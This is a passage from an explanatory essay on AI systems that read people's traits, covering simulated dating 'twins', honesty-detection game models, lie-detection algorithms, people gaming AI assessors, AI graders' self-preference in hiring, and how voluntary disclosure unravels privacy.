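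Liang models this trade-off by treating a personality as a point in space, with one dimension for each attribute that matters. A user wants the person closest to them. They can either meet a few random people and see the true distances, or let the platform choose the person whose clone is closest to the user's own clone. Each clone's position is the real person's position plus random error.

If people differ in a single attribute, measured from −1 to 1, and the user is at 0, the closest of *m* people the user meets is on average 1/(*m* + 1) away. This distance shrinks towards zero as the user meets more people. Adding candidates to the platform doesn't remove its error, because two clones can match exactly when the people they represent don't. If each clone's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, meeting 17 people gives a closer match on average than a platform with unlimited candidates.

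She finds that if compatibility depends on enough attributes, meeting two people gives a better expected match than searching any number of clones. In a simulation with 10,000 clones, this happened at 150 attributes or more, though the threshold depends on how accurate the clones are. With so many attributes, the clone that looks closest does so mostly because of chance errors.

But the stakes also shrink as the number of attributes grows. The table uses Liang's formulas for a user at the center of a space where everyone is within a distance of 1. Searching perfectly accurate clones of 10,000 people would be equivalent to meeting them all.

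| Number of attributes | Average distance to a random person | To the better of two | To the best of 10,000, read perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.94 |

With 150 attributes, meeting two people works better than using the platform, but hardly better than meeting one. Even a perfect reading of 10,000 people would find someone only about 6% closer than average. If personalities are this complicated, the model is as much a reason to doubt the value of perfect readings as of imperfect ones. If a few attributes matter most, or if many are correlated, accurate clones could help a lot.

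The model also overstates how much a date reveals, since it assumes that two people learn how compatible they are as soon as they meet. Real people may misjudge each other for months. And it treats compatibility as fixed before they meet, which Eastwick and Joel's review gives reason to doubt.

Liang also models a platform that has more data on some users than others. The users it knows more about are no more compatible on average, but it picks them more often, and almost always when there are many attributes. People who share little about themselves could therefore have trouble finding a partner even if they are just as compatible. Hard-to-read workers have a similar disadvantage in Kurlat and Scheuer's model of hiring.

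Evidence from simulated dates is mixed. Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, had a language model act out speed dates from people's profiles and predict which pairs would match. It ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one 60% of the time, compared with 61% for a simple regression on the same kind of information and 50% for guessing. *Cognibit* (2026) cites 77.8% accuracy for CogniPair, another system that predicts matches by simulating dates from profiles. That figure means little without knowing how common matches are, because if one pair in six matches, always predicting "no match" is right 83% of the time. Neither result shows whether the system can predict one person's attraction to another specific person, or only how popular each person is, which questionnaires can already predict.

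*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful test, by a team that includes CogniPair's developers. It used recordings of video calls between strangers, who afterwards rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. The researchers built an AI "twin" of each of 710 people from their other calls and questionnaire answers. They then had the twins of 355 pairs talk to each other and compared the twins' ratings with the real people's ratings.

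| Basis for predicting how much a pair liked each other | Correlation with real ratings |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.24 |
| The twins' simulated conversation | 0.28 |
| The real conversation, read by the same AI model | 0.32 |
| Questionnaires plus ratings each person gave and received in other calls | 0.33 |

The simulated conversation was nearly as informative as the real one, and it added some information to the questionnaires and past ratings. When the researchers substituted a conversation between another pair's twins, the correlation disappeared. Making the twins sound more like their owners made the predictions worse, partly because those twins kept repeating themselves.

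The twins were much worse at predicting one person's judgment. They correctly predicted which member of a pair had liked the other more 53–54% of the time, barely better than chance. The calls were also not dates, and most people gave high ratings, averaging 6 out of 7. Ye and colleagues conclude that people should treat a twin's recommendation as a hint and check it by meeting, which seems right for correlations of this size.

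AI might do better by reading people's reactions to each other. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Verbal Indicators of Romantic Attraction?*, ChatGPT and Claude 3 predicted the success of 964 speed dates with correlations of 0.12 to 0.23. *Researchers predict romantic attraction using brain signals and AI* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a small Israeli study that predicted attraction and rejection in a simulated dating app with moderate to high accuracy. If such methods became reliable, they could replace a rose as evidence of interest. But they would show only how someone feels now, and a person deciding whether to marry needs to know about the next 40 years.

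### When honesty pays

Trust raises a similar problem, because a business partner can promise to be honest and then cheat when nobody can catch them. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions help solve it. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating won't do it even when it would be profitable. If others can see this in the person's face, voice and manner, they will choose that person for ventures where a cheat could do serious damage. Each honest act may cost money, but being recognizably honest brings opportunities worth more.

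In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier distinguished people who keep agreements with anyone they expect to do the same from people who cheat whenever it pays. The cheats would do better if dispositions were completely hidden, but nobody would deal with them if everyone's disposition were transparent. Gauthier thought real people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their disposition better than chance but not with certainty. AI that reads honesty would make people more transparent.

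In a simple model of the effect, two people meet and can either do business or walk away. If they walk away, each gets 1. If both are honest, a deal gives each 2. A cheat who deals with an honest person gets 3 and leaves the victim with 0, and two cheats who deal get 1 each. Everyone sees an AI reading that correctly classifies a share *a* of honest people and the same share of cheats, and honest people deal only with those it classifies as honest.

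Two honest people do business if the AI reads both correctly, which happens with probability *a*². A cheat passes as honest with probability 1 − *a*. If a share *r* of the population is honest, an honest person gets 1 + *ra*² − (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) on average and a cheat gets 1 + 2*r*(1 − *a*). Honest people therefore do better than cheats when *a*²/(1 − *a*) is greater than (1 + *r*)/*r*. The payoffs in the table are for a population that is half honest.

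| Readings that are correct | Honest person's payoff | Cheat's payoff | Share of honest people above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.10 | 1.30 | Never pays |
| 80% | 1.22 | 1.20 | 45% |
| 90% | 1.36 | 1.10 | 14% |
| 99% | 1.49 | 1.01 | 1% |

Below about 73% accuracy, cheats do better no matter how many people are honest. Above it, the result depends on how many people are honest at the start. An AI system with 80% accuracy gives people a reason to become more honest if 60% of the population already is. If only 30% is, people still have a reason to become less honest, so the system may not help.

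Checking people also takes effort. Suppose an honest person gains 2 from an honest partner and nothing from a cheat, and identifying an honest partner for certain takes effort worth 0.5. Someone who checks nets 1.5, while someone who trusts everyone averages 2 times the share of people who are honest. Once that share passes 75%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so people stop and cheats begin to prosper again. Frank used this kind of reasoning to explain why honest and dishonest people coexist. If AI cut the effort to 0.1, the share of honest people would rise to 95%. It would reach 100% only if checking took no effort.

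### Lie detectors and accusations

No current system is known to read honesty as accurately as this argument requires. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, examines what happens when people get help with a narrower task, detecting a single lie. The researchers collected people's true and false statements about their weekend plans and trained a language model to tell them apart. The model was right about two-thirds of the time, while people usually do little better than chance.

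Other participants then judged the statements, with money at stake. Without the algorithm, they accused the writer of lying in only about a fifth of cases, although half the statements were false. People are reluctant to make accusations because a false one hurts an innocent person and can also harm the accuser. When participants could ask for the algorithm's prediction, only about a third did so. Those who did mostly followed it and accused the writer more than half the time. They were also more likely to act on a prediction of lying than participants who received one without asking.

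A more accurate judge can still do more harm to honest people. If participants without the algorithm accuse a fifth of writers more or less at random, they accuse about a fifth of the honest ones. That share rises to a third if they follow an algorithm that is wrong about a third of honest writers. The problem gets worse when lies are rare. If one statement in ten is false and the algorithm is right two-thirds of the time, more than four-fifths of the people it flags are telling the truth.

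People's reluctance to accuse has therefore been protecting honest people from bad guesses. It also protects liars, so if a system were nearly always right, honest people could be better off without that reluctance. The risk comes from less accurate systems that are still accurate enough to give people an excuse to accuse someone. A person who wouldn't call a colleague a liar on a hunch may do so if they can blame the software.

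### Resistance to moral scores

Even an accurate system would need people's consent, or at least their tolerance. *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2022) reports four experiments on how people feel about AI that turns records of their behavior into scores for traits such as loyalty or generosity.

In the first study, 446 people in Britain rated how acceptable it would be for AI to measure 17 traits and how well it would do so. For moral traits, 40% found it unacceptable and 26% acceptable. Opposition was stronger for mental health (49%) and weaker for other personality traits (34%). People who expected AI to measure a trait well were more willing to accept it, so some opponents might change their minds if the systems improved.

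Purcell and Bonnefon think a bias will get in the way. In two further experiments, they sorted about 990 Americans into 16 moral profiles by whether they scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. They showed each person an unlabeled chart of how common the 16 profiles were and asked which bar was theirs. In the first of these, 88% picked a bar that was too low, meaning they thought their profile was rarer than it was. In the second, they paid participants for correct answers and found very similar results.

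The study's design explains part of that figure. Most people have common profiles, and someone with the most common one can only err by guessing too low, so random guesses would also produce many underestimates. But one in eight random guesses would pick one of the two most common profiles, and very few participants chose profiles that common, so some of them do seem to have thought their morals were rarer than they are.

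The last experiment connected this belief to AI. Most of the 506 participants expected AI to make more mistakes about people with unusual morals. The more strongly they believed this, the worse they expected AI to judge their own morals. These results suggest that honest people might turn down an AI reading that would help them because they expect it to misjudge them.

Participants in the experiments gave opinions about a hypothetical system, so the results can't show what people would do if refusing a score meant losing a loan or a date. The questions were also about AI scoring in general, and people might object to being scored themselves but still look up everyone else's scores.

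### Trust with and without proof

If the readings became nearly perfect and people accepted them, everyone could trust others based on proof. For many purposes, this would clearly be progress. Someone buying a used car from a stranger, for example, wants the car to work and loses nothing by knowing that the seller is honest.

Taking a risk on a friend or partner often signals commitment. Someone who is 95% sure that a friend will repay $1,000 accepts an expected loss of $50 by lending it. The friend learns that the lender was willing to bear that risk for them. If the lender first consults a perfect reading of the friend's trustworthiness, the risk disappears, and the loan shows only that the lender had $1,000 to spare.

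Today, people who trust a new partner without proof have no alternative, so others infer little from their trust. If AI readings of a partner's traits were easy to get, choosing not to get one would become a way to show faith in that partner, and getting one might come across as an insult. But the gesture would be hard to believe, because a skeptical person could get a reading in secret and pretend not to have.

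The grounds for verified trust may also depend on what the AI reads. If it reads disposition, the trusted person is honest and would behave well unobserved. If it mostly reads past conduct, a dishonest person has a reason to behave well for as long as their record matters to them. Their partners would be safe in everyday dealings but exposed once a single betrayal became worth more than the record. Frank's honest person is valuable because conscience would still keep them from betraying a partner in that situation.

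## Gaming an AI assessor

People whose partners check their past conduct have a reason to behave well for the sake of their record, and a similar reason to change anything else an AI system reads about them. In most studies of how accurately AI reads ability and character, the volunteers had nothing to gain from a good score, so readings may become less accurate once a job or a loan depends on them.

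### Changing the trait, the behavior or the data

Suppose a bank uses AI to estimate people's reliability from their messages and payment records. A borrower who wants a better score could become more reliable by building lasting habits. They could also act reliably only until the loan comes through, for example by answering every message within the hour. Or they could keep behaving as before and have another AI system rewrite their messages to sound well organized.

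Becoming more reliable harms nobody, because the AI's reading stays accurate and the bank gets a better borrower. Rewriting messages is the clearest case of gaming, because it takes effort, leaves the borrower just as risky, and can move them ahead of people who are more likely to repay. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) distinguishes real improvement, which changes a feature that affects the outcome, from gaming, which changes one that doesn't.

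Acting reliably for a while is harder to classify. The bank gains from every on-time payment, but those payments may mislead it about what the borrower will do after receiving the money.

People sometimes game an assessment even when they could improve instead. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models applicants who face a pass mark and can improve, manipulate their data or do nothing. Some would be certain to pass if they improved, but they manipulate their data because it is easier, even though it may fail.

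### How a more precise test can select worse applicants

*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows that an assessor can be better off with noisier measurements when people prepare for the assessment. In the paper's model, the assessor approves or rejects each applicant after seeing a score, which is the applicant's effort plus random noise. Effort is easier for higher types, and everyone values approval equally.

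In one of their examples, types are spread evenly from 5 to 15. Passing adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and each unit of effort subtracts 1 divided by their type, so a type-10 applicant would exert at most 10 units of effort to pass. The assessor gains the applicant's type minus 11 from each approval, so only types above 11 are worth approving. Since the average type is 10, an assessor with no information would reject everyone. An assessor who saw types perfectly would gain 0.80 per applicant.

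The table solves this example for different amounts of noise, using one of the noise distributions that Si and Zhou consider.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Lowest type that makes an effort | Assessor's gain per applicant | Gain if the assessor commits to the best standard in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 11.0 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 3.6 | 9.8 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
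| Almost none | 7.8 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

In the top row, only qualified applicants prepare. A little less noise helps the assessor, because fewer people pass by luck without preparing and fewer of those who prepare fail through bad luck. But less noise also makes preparation less likely to be wasted, so some people below 11 start to prepare too. Once nearly everyone who prepares passes and nearly everyone else fails, there is little luck left to remove, and more precision mainly draws in more unqualified people. With almost no noise, 72% of applicants pass, and 45% of those who pass are unqualified.

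A rule demanding 11 units of effort, which only types above 11 would be willing to supply, wouldn't solve this because the assessor wouldn't want to enforce it. If only qualified people tried to reach 11, a score just below 11 would almost certainly belong to a qualified person who had been unlucky, and the assessor would want to approve them. Applicants can foresee this, so some unqualified people try too, and more join them until approving applicants near the standard gains the assessor nothing on average.

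An assessor that can commit to its standard in advance avoids the problem. It sets the standard high enough that only qualified people try, and more precision then always helps. But able applicants spend more to pass. With almost no noise, a type-15 applicant spends 73% of the value of passing when the assessor commits to a standard of 11, compared with 52% when it can't commit.

Committing to a noisier test would also help, though less, and only if applicants can see which test the assessor uses. An assessor that chooses in private will always pick the most precise test, because more precision helps it however applicants behave. Applicants expect this and prepare accordingly.

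The model also implies that an assessor can gain more from applicants who are harder to read. Suppose two groups have the same mix of types, but the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 3.6 for the first group and 1.8 for the second. The assessor approves about 45% of the first group and 62% of the second, but it gains more per applicant from the first because fewer of its unqualified members prepare. Si and Zhou point out that an institution might therefore seek out applicants from a group that it rejects more often.

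### Which AI assessments have this problem

The pitfall arises because people can rehearse the performance that the score measures. A perfect reading of the type itself would gain the assessor the full 0.80, and nobody would have to prepare. If a reading were noisy but effort couldn't change it, reducing the noise would never make the assessor worse off.

Interviews and coding tests fit Si and Zhou's model fairly closely, since applicants can practice for both. Years of ordinary work messages come closer to revealing the type, at least if people wrote them without an assessor in mind. But rehearsal can still affect a system that reads the type. Si and Zhou briefly discuss a score that adds effort to type, so that talent and preparation can substitute for each other. They don't solve that version, but they expect more precision to draw in unqualified people there too. AI that reads character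 from an interview probably belongs in this category, because the applicant's character and preparation both affect the answers.

The pitfall depends on a pass mark, which makes people just short of it switch from no effort to a lot of effort. In another of Si and Zhou's examples, the reward rises smoothly with the applicant's reputation. More precision then makes everyone work harder, but the assessor still learns more.

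Competition for a fixed number of places also helps, because the assessor takes the highest scorers and has no standard to relax. The pitfall is therefore a bigger concern for loans, licenses and "trusted member" badges than for a single job vacancy. The result is theoretical, and Si and Zhou don't test it on any AI system.

### Why differences in gaming ability matter

Gaming makes scores less accurate when some people are better at it than others. If everyone inflated their score by 10 points, an assessor who knew this could subtract 10 from each score and lose no information, though people would still have wasted their effort.

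*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this problem. Each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can do more. An assessor who sees a score of 80 can't tell whether the person would naturally have scored 80 or would have scored 60 without coaching. As the stakes rise, the assessor learns more from scores about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

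To gauge the size of the effect in a simple case, suppose natural scores and gaming abilities vary equally and are unrelated. Let *b* be the share of the variation in natural scores that observed scores explain, which is also the weight a rational assessor puts on the observed score. Each person inflates their score by their gaming ability × *S* × *b*, where *S* measures the stakes. Then *b* satisfies *b* + *S*²*b*³ = 1. Observed scores explain 68% of the variation in natural scores when *S* is 1, 50% when *S* is 2, and 20% when *S* is 10.

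More observers have the same effect as higher stakes. If a second employer starts using the score for an equally important decision, *S* doubles from 1 to 2 and the score becomes less informative to the first employer, even though that employer has changed nothing. If employers, lenders and dating services all used the same AI reading of a person's traits, it could become less accurate for each of them.

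One response is to rely on the score less than seems justified. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) recommends this to a decision-maker who can commit to it. When *S* is 2 in the example above, the natural weight is 0.5. A weight of 0.42 discourages enough gaming to reduce the average squared error by about 8%. But once people game less, a weight above 0.42 would give more accurate estimates, so the decision-maker is tempted to raise it.

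*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) shows how an outside scoring company can help with this temptation. The company combines several features of a person, such as their debts and the length of their credit history, into a single score. The best score puts too little weight on some features, to discourage people from distorting them, and too much on others, so that it remains correct on average. The lender would like to undo this adjustment but can't, because it sees only the combined score.

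Suppose there are two equally good but noisy measures of ability, and applicants can game only one of them. An employer that sees both might put a weight of 0.40 on the measure applicants can't game and 0.21 on the other. If the employer instead sees only the best combined score, the weights are about 0.43 and 0.18. Its average squared error falls by only about 1%, so hiding the separate measures doesn't always help much. Ball finds that a measure's weight needs a larger reduction when people differ more in their ability to distort it or when its undistorted value is more informative about quality.

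### How people behave when AI is judging

People describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think AI will judge them, according to 12 studies with a total of 13,342 participants in *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025). In one study, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected AI.

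A field test found a similar result. Freelancers applying for an event-planning job on Upwork rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical if the advertisement said AI would assess them, and 4.02 if it said a human would. The researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment on the platform, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments.

People seem to describe themselves differently to AI because they believe it gives more weight to analysis than to emotion. When participants first had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, they described themselves much as they did to a human. Telling people that AI would do the early assessment but a human would make the final decision also reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

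This belief may be false for any particular system, in which case people distort their answers without improving their chances. The distortion can still affect who gets selected. With a cutoff of 6 on the seven-point scale, Goergen and colleagues calculate that 27% of participants would be selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment. That figure probably overstates the effect of AI, because some people's answers would cross the cutoff by chance if they took the questionnaire twice. An employer could offset a uniform shift by raising the cutoff, but this wouldn't correct for some people adjusting more than others. For example, the effect was stronger among younger people.

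These measures all involve what people say about themselves. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) studied the work people produce instead. They paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%, and told them that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge the captions.

| | Human judge | ChatGPT judge |
|---|---|---|
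| Average length of a caption | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time spent on a caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with signs of outside help, mainly pasted text | About 10% | About 20% |

Among captions of the same length, those written for ChatGPT were also between 0.12 and 0.21 standard deviations worse, whether people or GPT-4o graded them. They may not have been worse overall, because the AI-judged group wrote longer captions and this comparison removes any benefit of the extra length. The use of outside tools doesn't explain the lower quality, since captions written with help tended to be better.

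An employer might still prefer the AI judge, because grading every caption cost $11.67 with AI and $6,480 with graduate students. But if workers respond to the AI judge by pasting in text from elsewhere, the employer learns less from their captions about what they can do.

Personality questionnaires are especially easy to fake in this way. According to research that Goergen and colleagues cite, people are most likely to fake when they know what a test measures and can guess which answers the assessor wants. A language model can supply both from the job advertisement and then answer every question as the ideal applicant would. Even a minority of applicants can ruin the result. If 20% of applicants submit near-perfect answers from a language model and an employer picks the top 10%, nearly everyone picked will have used the model, even if the questionnaire measures the other 80% as well as before.

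### AI graders and AI-written text

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports that applicants in a hiring simulation were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist if they wrote with the same AI model that the employer used for screening.

Xu and colleagues started with 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools were common. They had language models rewrite only the summary at the top, typically about 50 words. In each round of the simulation, they took five candidates from one of 24 occupations and gave a model two résumés for each candidate, one with the candidate's own summary and one with the model's version. The model had to choose four of the ten résumés. An unbiased model would choose two of each kind on average, but all three models they tested favored résumés with their own summaries, most strongly in fields such as sales and accounting.

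The size of the advantage depends on how the percentages are read. If a 60% advantage means 1.6 times as likely to be selected, the models' versions took about 2.5 of the four places. But elsewhere Xu and colleagues use "more likely" for the difference between two selection rates, which would make it 3.5.

Their best-known pairwise result, a bias of 67% to 82% for the larger models after adjusting for writing quality, is also a gap between two rates. A model with an 82% bias picks its own version 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time.

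All of these figures compare AI writing with human writing. When models compared their own writing with another model's, their preference for their own was weaker and less consistent. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Much of the reported advantage may therefore come from using any AI model, and would shrink if every applicant used one.

A newer audit, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), supports this. Nine models graded cover letters that eleven models had written for the same 500 candidates. When the graders could also see the CV, the strongest preference any model showed for its own letters was 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, and one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed essentially none. By comparison, well-suited candidates scored an average of 2.25 points higher than moderately suited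 ones when judged on their CVs alone.

Small differences can still matter near a cutoff. Pagan and colleagues calculated what would happen if all the stronger candidates for a job used one model and all the weaker ones used another. In the worst pairing, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the choice of model. Random variation in the scores displaced about two more, as it would have if everyone had used the same model. Real applicants wouldn't divide this neatly, so the usual effect of model choice should be smaller. But the models that did worst were small ones that people can run for free on a laptop, which puts applicants who can't pay for a better one at a disadvantage.

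The graders' preferences mostly followed measurable features of the writing. When given only the letter, they rewarded similarity to the job advertisement far more than anything else. An applicant therefore doesn't need to know which model the employer uses, because a letter that echoes the advertisement should do well with most models.

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies for self-preference. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%. Letting it vote with two small models that had little self-preference reduced the bias to 30%. Most of that second reduction would occur even with two coin flips in place of the small models, which would cut the bias to 41%. A remedy should also leave the grader able to recognize good candidates, but a lower bias doesn't show that the grader still can.

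### Defenses and their costs

A long record of behavior is harder to game than an interview. To look reliable across ten years of work messages, someone would have to keep up the act for ten years, and their colleagues would get most of the benefits of a reliable co-worker. Ball describes a model by Alessandro Bonatti and Gonzalo Cisternas in which giving extra weight to the distant past can make scores more informative.

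Long records, however, respond slowly to real change. If a score gives ten years equal weight, someone who becomes much more reliable will see only a tenth of the improvement in their score after a year. People then have less reason to improve, even though improving is the one response to assessment that harms nobody. Newcomers have no record to show, and everyone else has to hand over years of private data. The hardest records to game date from before people knew that AI would read them, and these become less relevant every year.

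Supervision makes it harder for people to hand a task to an AI system, but it doesn't stop them from rehearsing. A very precise supervised test with a pass mark could therefore still have Si and Zhou's pitfall. If able people spend weeks preparing for the test, they also lose part of the saving from replacing costly signals with AI.

Keeping the criteria secret makes gaming harder because people don't know what to change, but it also keeps them from learning what to improve. Applicants who can afford coaching, or who know someone at the company, may learn the criteria anyway. Secrecy also may not stop people from changing their answers. Participants in experiments by Goergen and colleagues didn't know what the AI was looking for, so they guessed and changed their answers to fit the guess. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025), a Harvard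 Business Review article, instead recommends that companies say openly what the AI evaluates and check regularly whether candidates are becoming more alike.

Secrecy may also conflict with the law. Goergen and colleagues list rules in the European Union, Illinois and New York City that require employers to disclose their use of AI assessment. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the EU's AI Act also requires information about how the system makes decisions.

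An assessor could instead assume that people will game the system and allow for it. Ball cites a field experiment by Daniel Björkegren and colleagues in which a decision rule that accounted for manipulation did better than one trained without considering it. Building such a rule requires knowing how hard each feature is to manipulate. That can change quickly, as it did for cover letters after ChatGPT, so the assessor would have to keep measuring it.

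Ball's model also suggests a way to publish the criteria without giving up all protection against gaming. In the model, applicants know exactly how the assessor calculates the score, while the employer sees only the total and not the separate features. An outside assessor could therefore tell applicants how it weighs each kind of evidence and give employers only the result. But an employer who sees only a total can't adapt it to a particular job or easily spot a mistake in it. And if the employer can observe some of the features itself, perhaps by holding its own interview, it can partly undo the adjustment that discouraged gaming.

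## Whether people can decline to be read

Someone who doesn't want to game an AI assessor could refuse to be assessed. But employers can draw conclusions from a refusal, and if they assume the worst, a legal right to refuse does little to protect people who value privacy.

People can refuse only when the assessor needs something from them, such as an interview or access to their messages. Guenzel and colleagues could score MBA graduates' LinkedIn photos without needing anything from the graduates, because the photos were already online.

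### Why silence becomes bad news

Suppose an AI system accurately scores everyone's reliability, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Nobody can forge a score, and each person decides whether to show theirs. Employers value people who show a score at that score, and they value everyone else at that group's average score.

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and nobody shows theirs, employers value everyone at 50, so anyone above 50 gains by disclosing. Once those people disclose, the rest have scores between 0 and 50, and employers value them at 25. People between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing too, which lowers the value of silence to 12.5. After six rounds, only people with scores below 1.6 are still silent. Economists call this process *unraveling*. It can happen at once, because people who can follow the argument will disclose without waiting for the earlier rounds.

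The legal scholar Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, credits the unraveling argument to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who developed it independently around 1981. The argument applies only when people can prove the information, as a tenant can prove income with payslips, and when fraud is penalized. Until now, hardly anyone could prove that they were reliable, but a believable AI reading would make reliability as easy to prove as income.

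Someone with a score of 30 loses from this even though they still have the right to refuse. Employers valued them at 50 when no one disclosed. Now employers value them at 30 if they disclose and at almost nothing if they don't, so they disclose. People above 50 gain what people below 50 lose, unless the information also helps employers put people in suitable jobs.

### What stops the unraveling

If disclosing has a cost, some people stay silent. Suppose the cost is equivalent to 10 points. Unraveling then stops at 20, because people below 20 average 10, so someone with exactly 20 would gain only 10 points by disclosing, which equals the cost. In this example, people whose scores are below twice the cost stay silent.

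AI could make it very cheap to read people's traits. The main drawback would then be that people mind being read, some much more than others. The table shows a hypothetical case in which some people would give up 40 points to avoid being read, the rest don't mind at all, and both groups have the same mix of scores.

| Share of people who mind | Employers' valuation of a silent person | Score above which people who mind disclose anyway |
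|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 80 |
| 50% | 28 | 68 |
| 10% | 13 | 53 |
| 1% | 4 | 44 |

Someone with a score of 50 who minds being read stays silent in the first three cases, and employers treat them as if they had scored 40, 28 or 13. In the last case, they agree to be read. Refusing is therefore tolerable only when many others with good scores also refuse.

People also lose less by refusing when readings are inaccurate. If scores correlate only 0.3 with reliability, a sensible employer's estimate moves only 30% of the way from the average of 50 to the score, so the employer values a person who scores 100 at 65 and a person who scores 0 at 35. With a disclosure cost of 10, only people who score above 67 then disclose, and employers value those who stay silent at 45, compared with 10 when the reading was perfect. Many current AI personality readings are about this weak, so people can still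 refuse them with little penalty, but the penalty will grow if the readings improve.

Unraveling is also incomplete if some people have no score and can't prove it, because employers then can't tell whether a silent person is hiding something. If 20% of people have no score and are average as a group, employers value a silent person at 31, but if only 1% have none, the value falls to 9. Peppet, who takes this condition from work by Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, Andrew Postlewaite and Kotaro Suzumura, doubts that it will protect much privacy, since a car rental company, for example, knows that its customers know how fast they are driving. People may not know what an AI system would conclude from their data, but if anyone could get a score in an afternoon, employers might treat not having one as a choice.

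### Do observers assume the worst?

The argument also depends on observers being suspicious enough of silence, and in laboratory experiments they often aren't. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), participants with private information chose whether to reveal it to someone who had to guess it. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many guessers underestimated how bad the withheld news was, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. The participants who withheld information mostly expected this, so staying silent was reasonable.

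In two labor-market experiments, workers could pay to reveal their productivity. *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015) found that unraveling was common but that workers revealed their productivity less often than theory predicts. A computer played the employers, so naive employers can't explain the result. *Voluntary Disclosure of Private Information and Unraveling in the Market for Lemons* (Benndorf, 2018) also found too little disclosure. Workers were reluctant to disclose, and the employers' bids encouraged that reluctance.

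These results are less reassuring for someone facing a professional assessor. Employers and insurers see how people who withheld information turn out, so they get the repeated feedback that many of the guessers lacked. An AI system trained on those records could learn what silence predicts without anyone working through the theory. A first date or a new neighbor is more likely to overlook what silence implies.

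It is also easier to assume the worst about someone who withholds a score when the score has a known minimum, such as 0 on a reliability scale from 0 to 100. Peppet describes a study by Alan Mathios of salad dressings before American law required nutrition labels. Low-fat dressings consistently had labels, while those with more fat did not. Fat content, by contrast, has no obvious upper limit, so shoppers couldn't tell whether an unlabeled dressing was moderately fatty or much worse.

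### From discounts to penalties

Peppet's article applies unraveling to personal data. One of his examples is a driver who let his insurer monitor his car in return for a discount of up to 25%. Careful drivers accept the discount first, which leaves the ordinary pool riskier on average and gives the insurer reason to charge the remaining drivers more. Those drivers then pay a penalty for refusing the monitor, even though the insurer offered only discounts.

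Peppet imagines that people will eventually carry a "personal prospectus", a digital file of verified records about their health, work, finances and conduct that they can share with a click. Privacy law has mostly tried to give people more control over their information. Peppet argues that control can't stop unraveling, because people who control their information can disclose it, so others can ask them to. He quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León. Once masses of people have opted in, the executive said, opting out "actually puts more of a flag on you".

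One objection is that a reckless driver has no right to premiums subsidized by careful drivers. Peppet takes this seriously and admits that the harm of pressured disclosure is hard to define. He replies that when disclosing is people's best option, the fact that nobody forced them doesn't mean they chose freely. That reply is more convincing for traits people can't change. A reckless driver can slow down, and the driver with the monitor said it put him on his best behavior.

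Norms can discourage people from disclosing information, though Peppet expects them to be weak when the information is worth money. He cites a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that made SAT scores optional. Applicants with the highest scores disclosed them, but Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold scores even when the scores were reasonably good. The researchers suggest that these groups may have developed a norm against a test they considered biased. People who distrust AI assessment might do the same, but in the example above, someone with a score of 50 who refused on principle could be treated as if they had scored 13.

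### Choosing a human interviewer

An employer could offer applicants a different assessment instead of letting them skip assessment. In the Philippine interview experiment, one group could choose between an AI interviewer and a human one. *Choice as Signal*, a working paper by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, uses the experiment's data to model what happens when employers learn something from that choice. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes the results, and the table compares them with assigning interviewers at random.

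| | Firms | Stronger applicants | Weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms ignore the choice | Lose | Applicants gain overall | Applicants gain overall |
| Firms use the choice, and applicants don't know | Gain | Gain | Lose |
| Firms use the choice, and applicants know | Gain slightly | Gain slightly | Lose |

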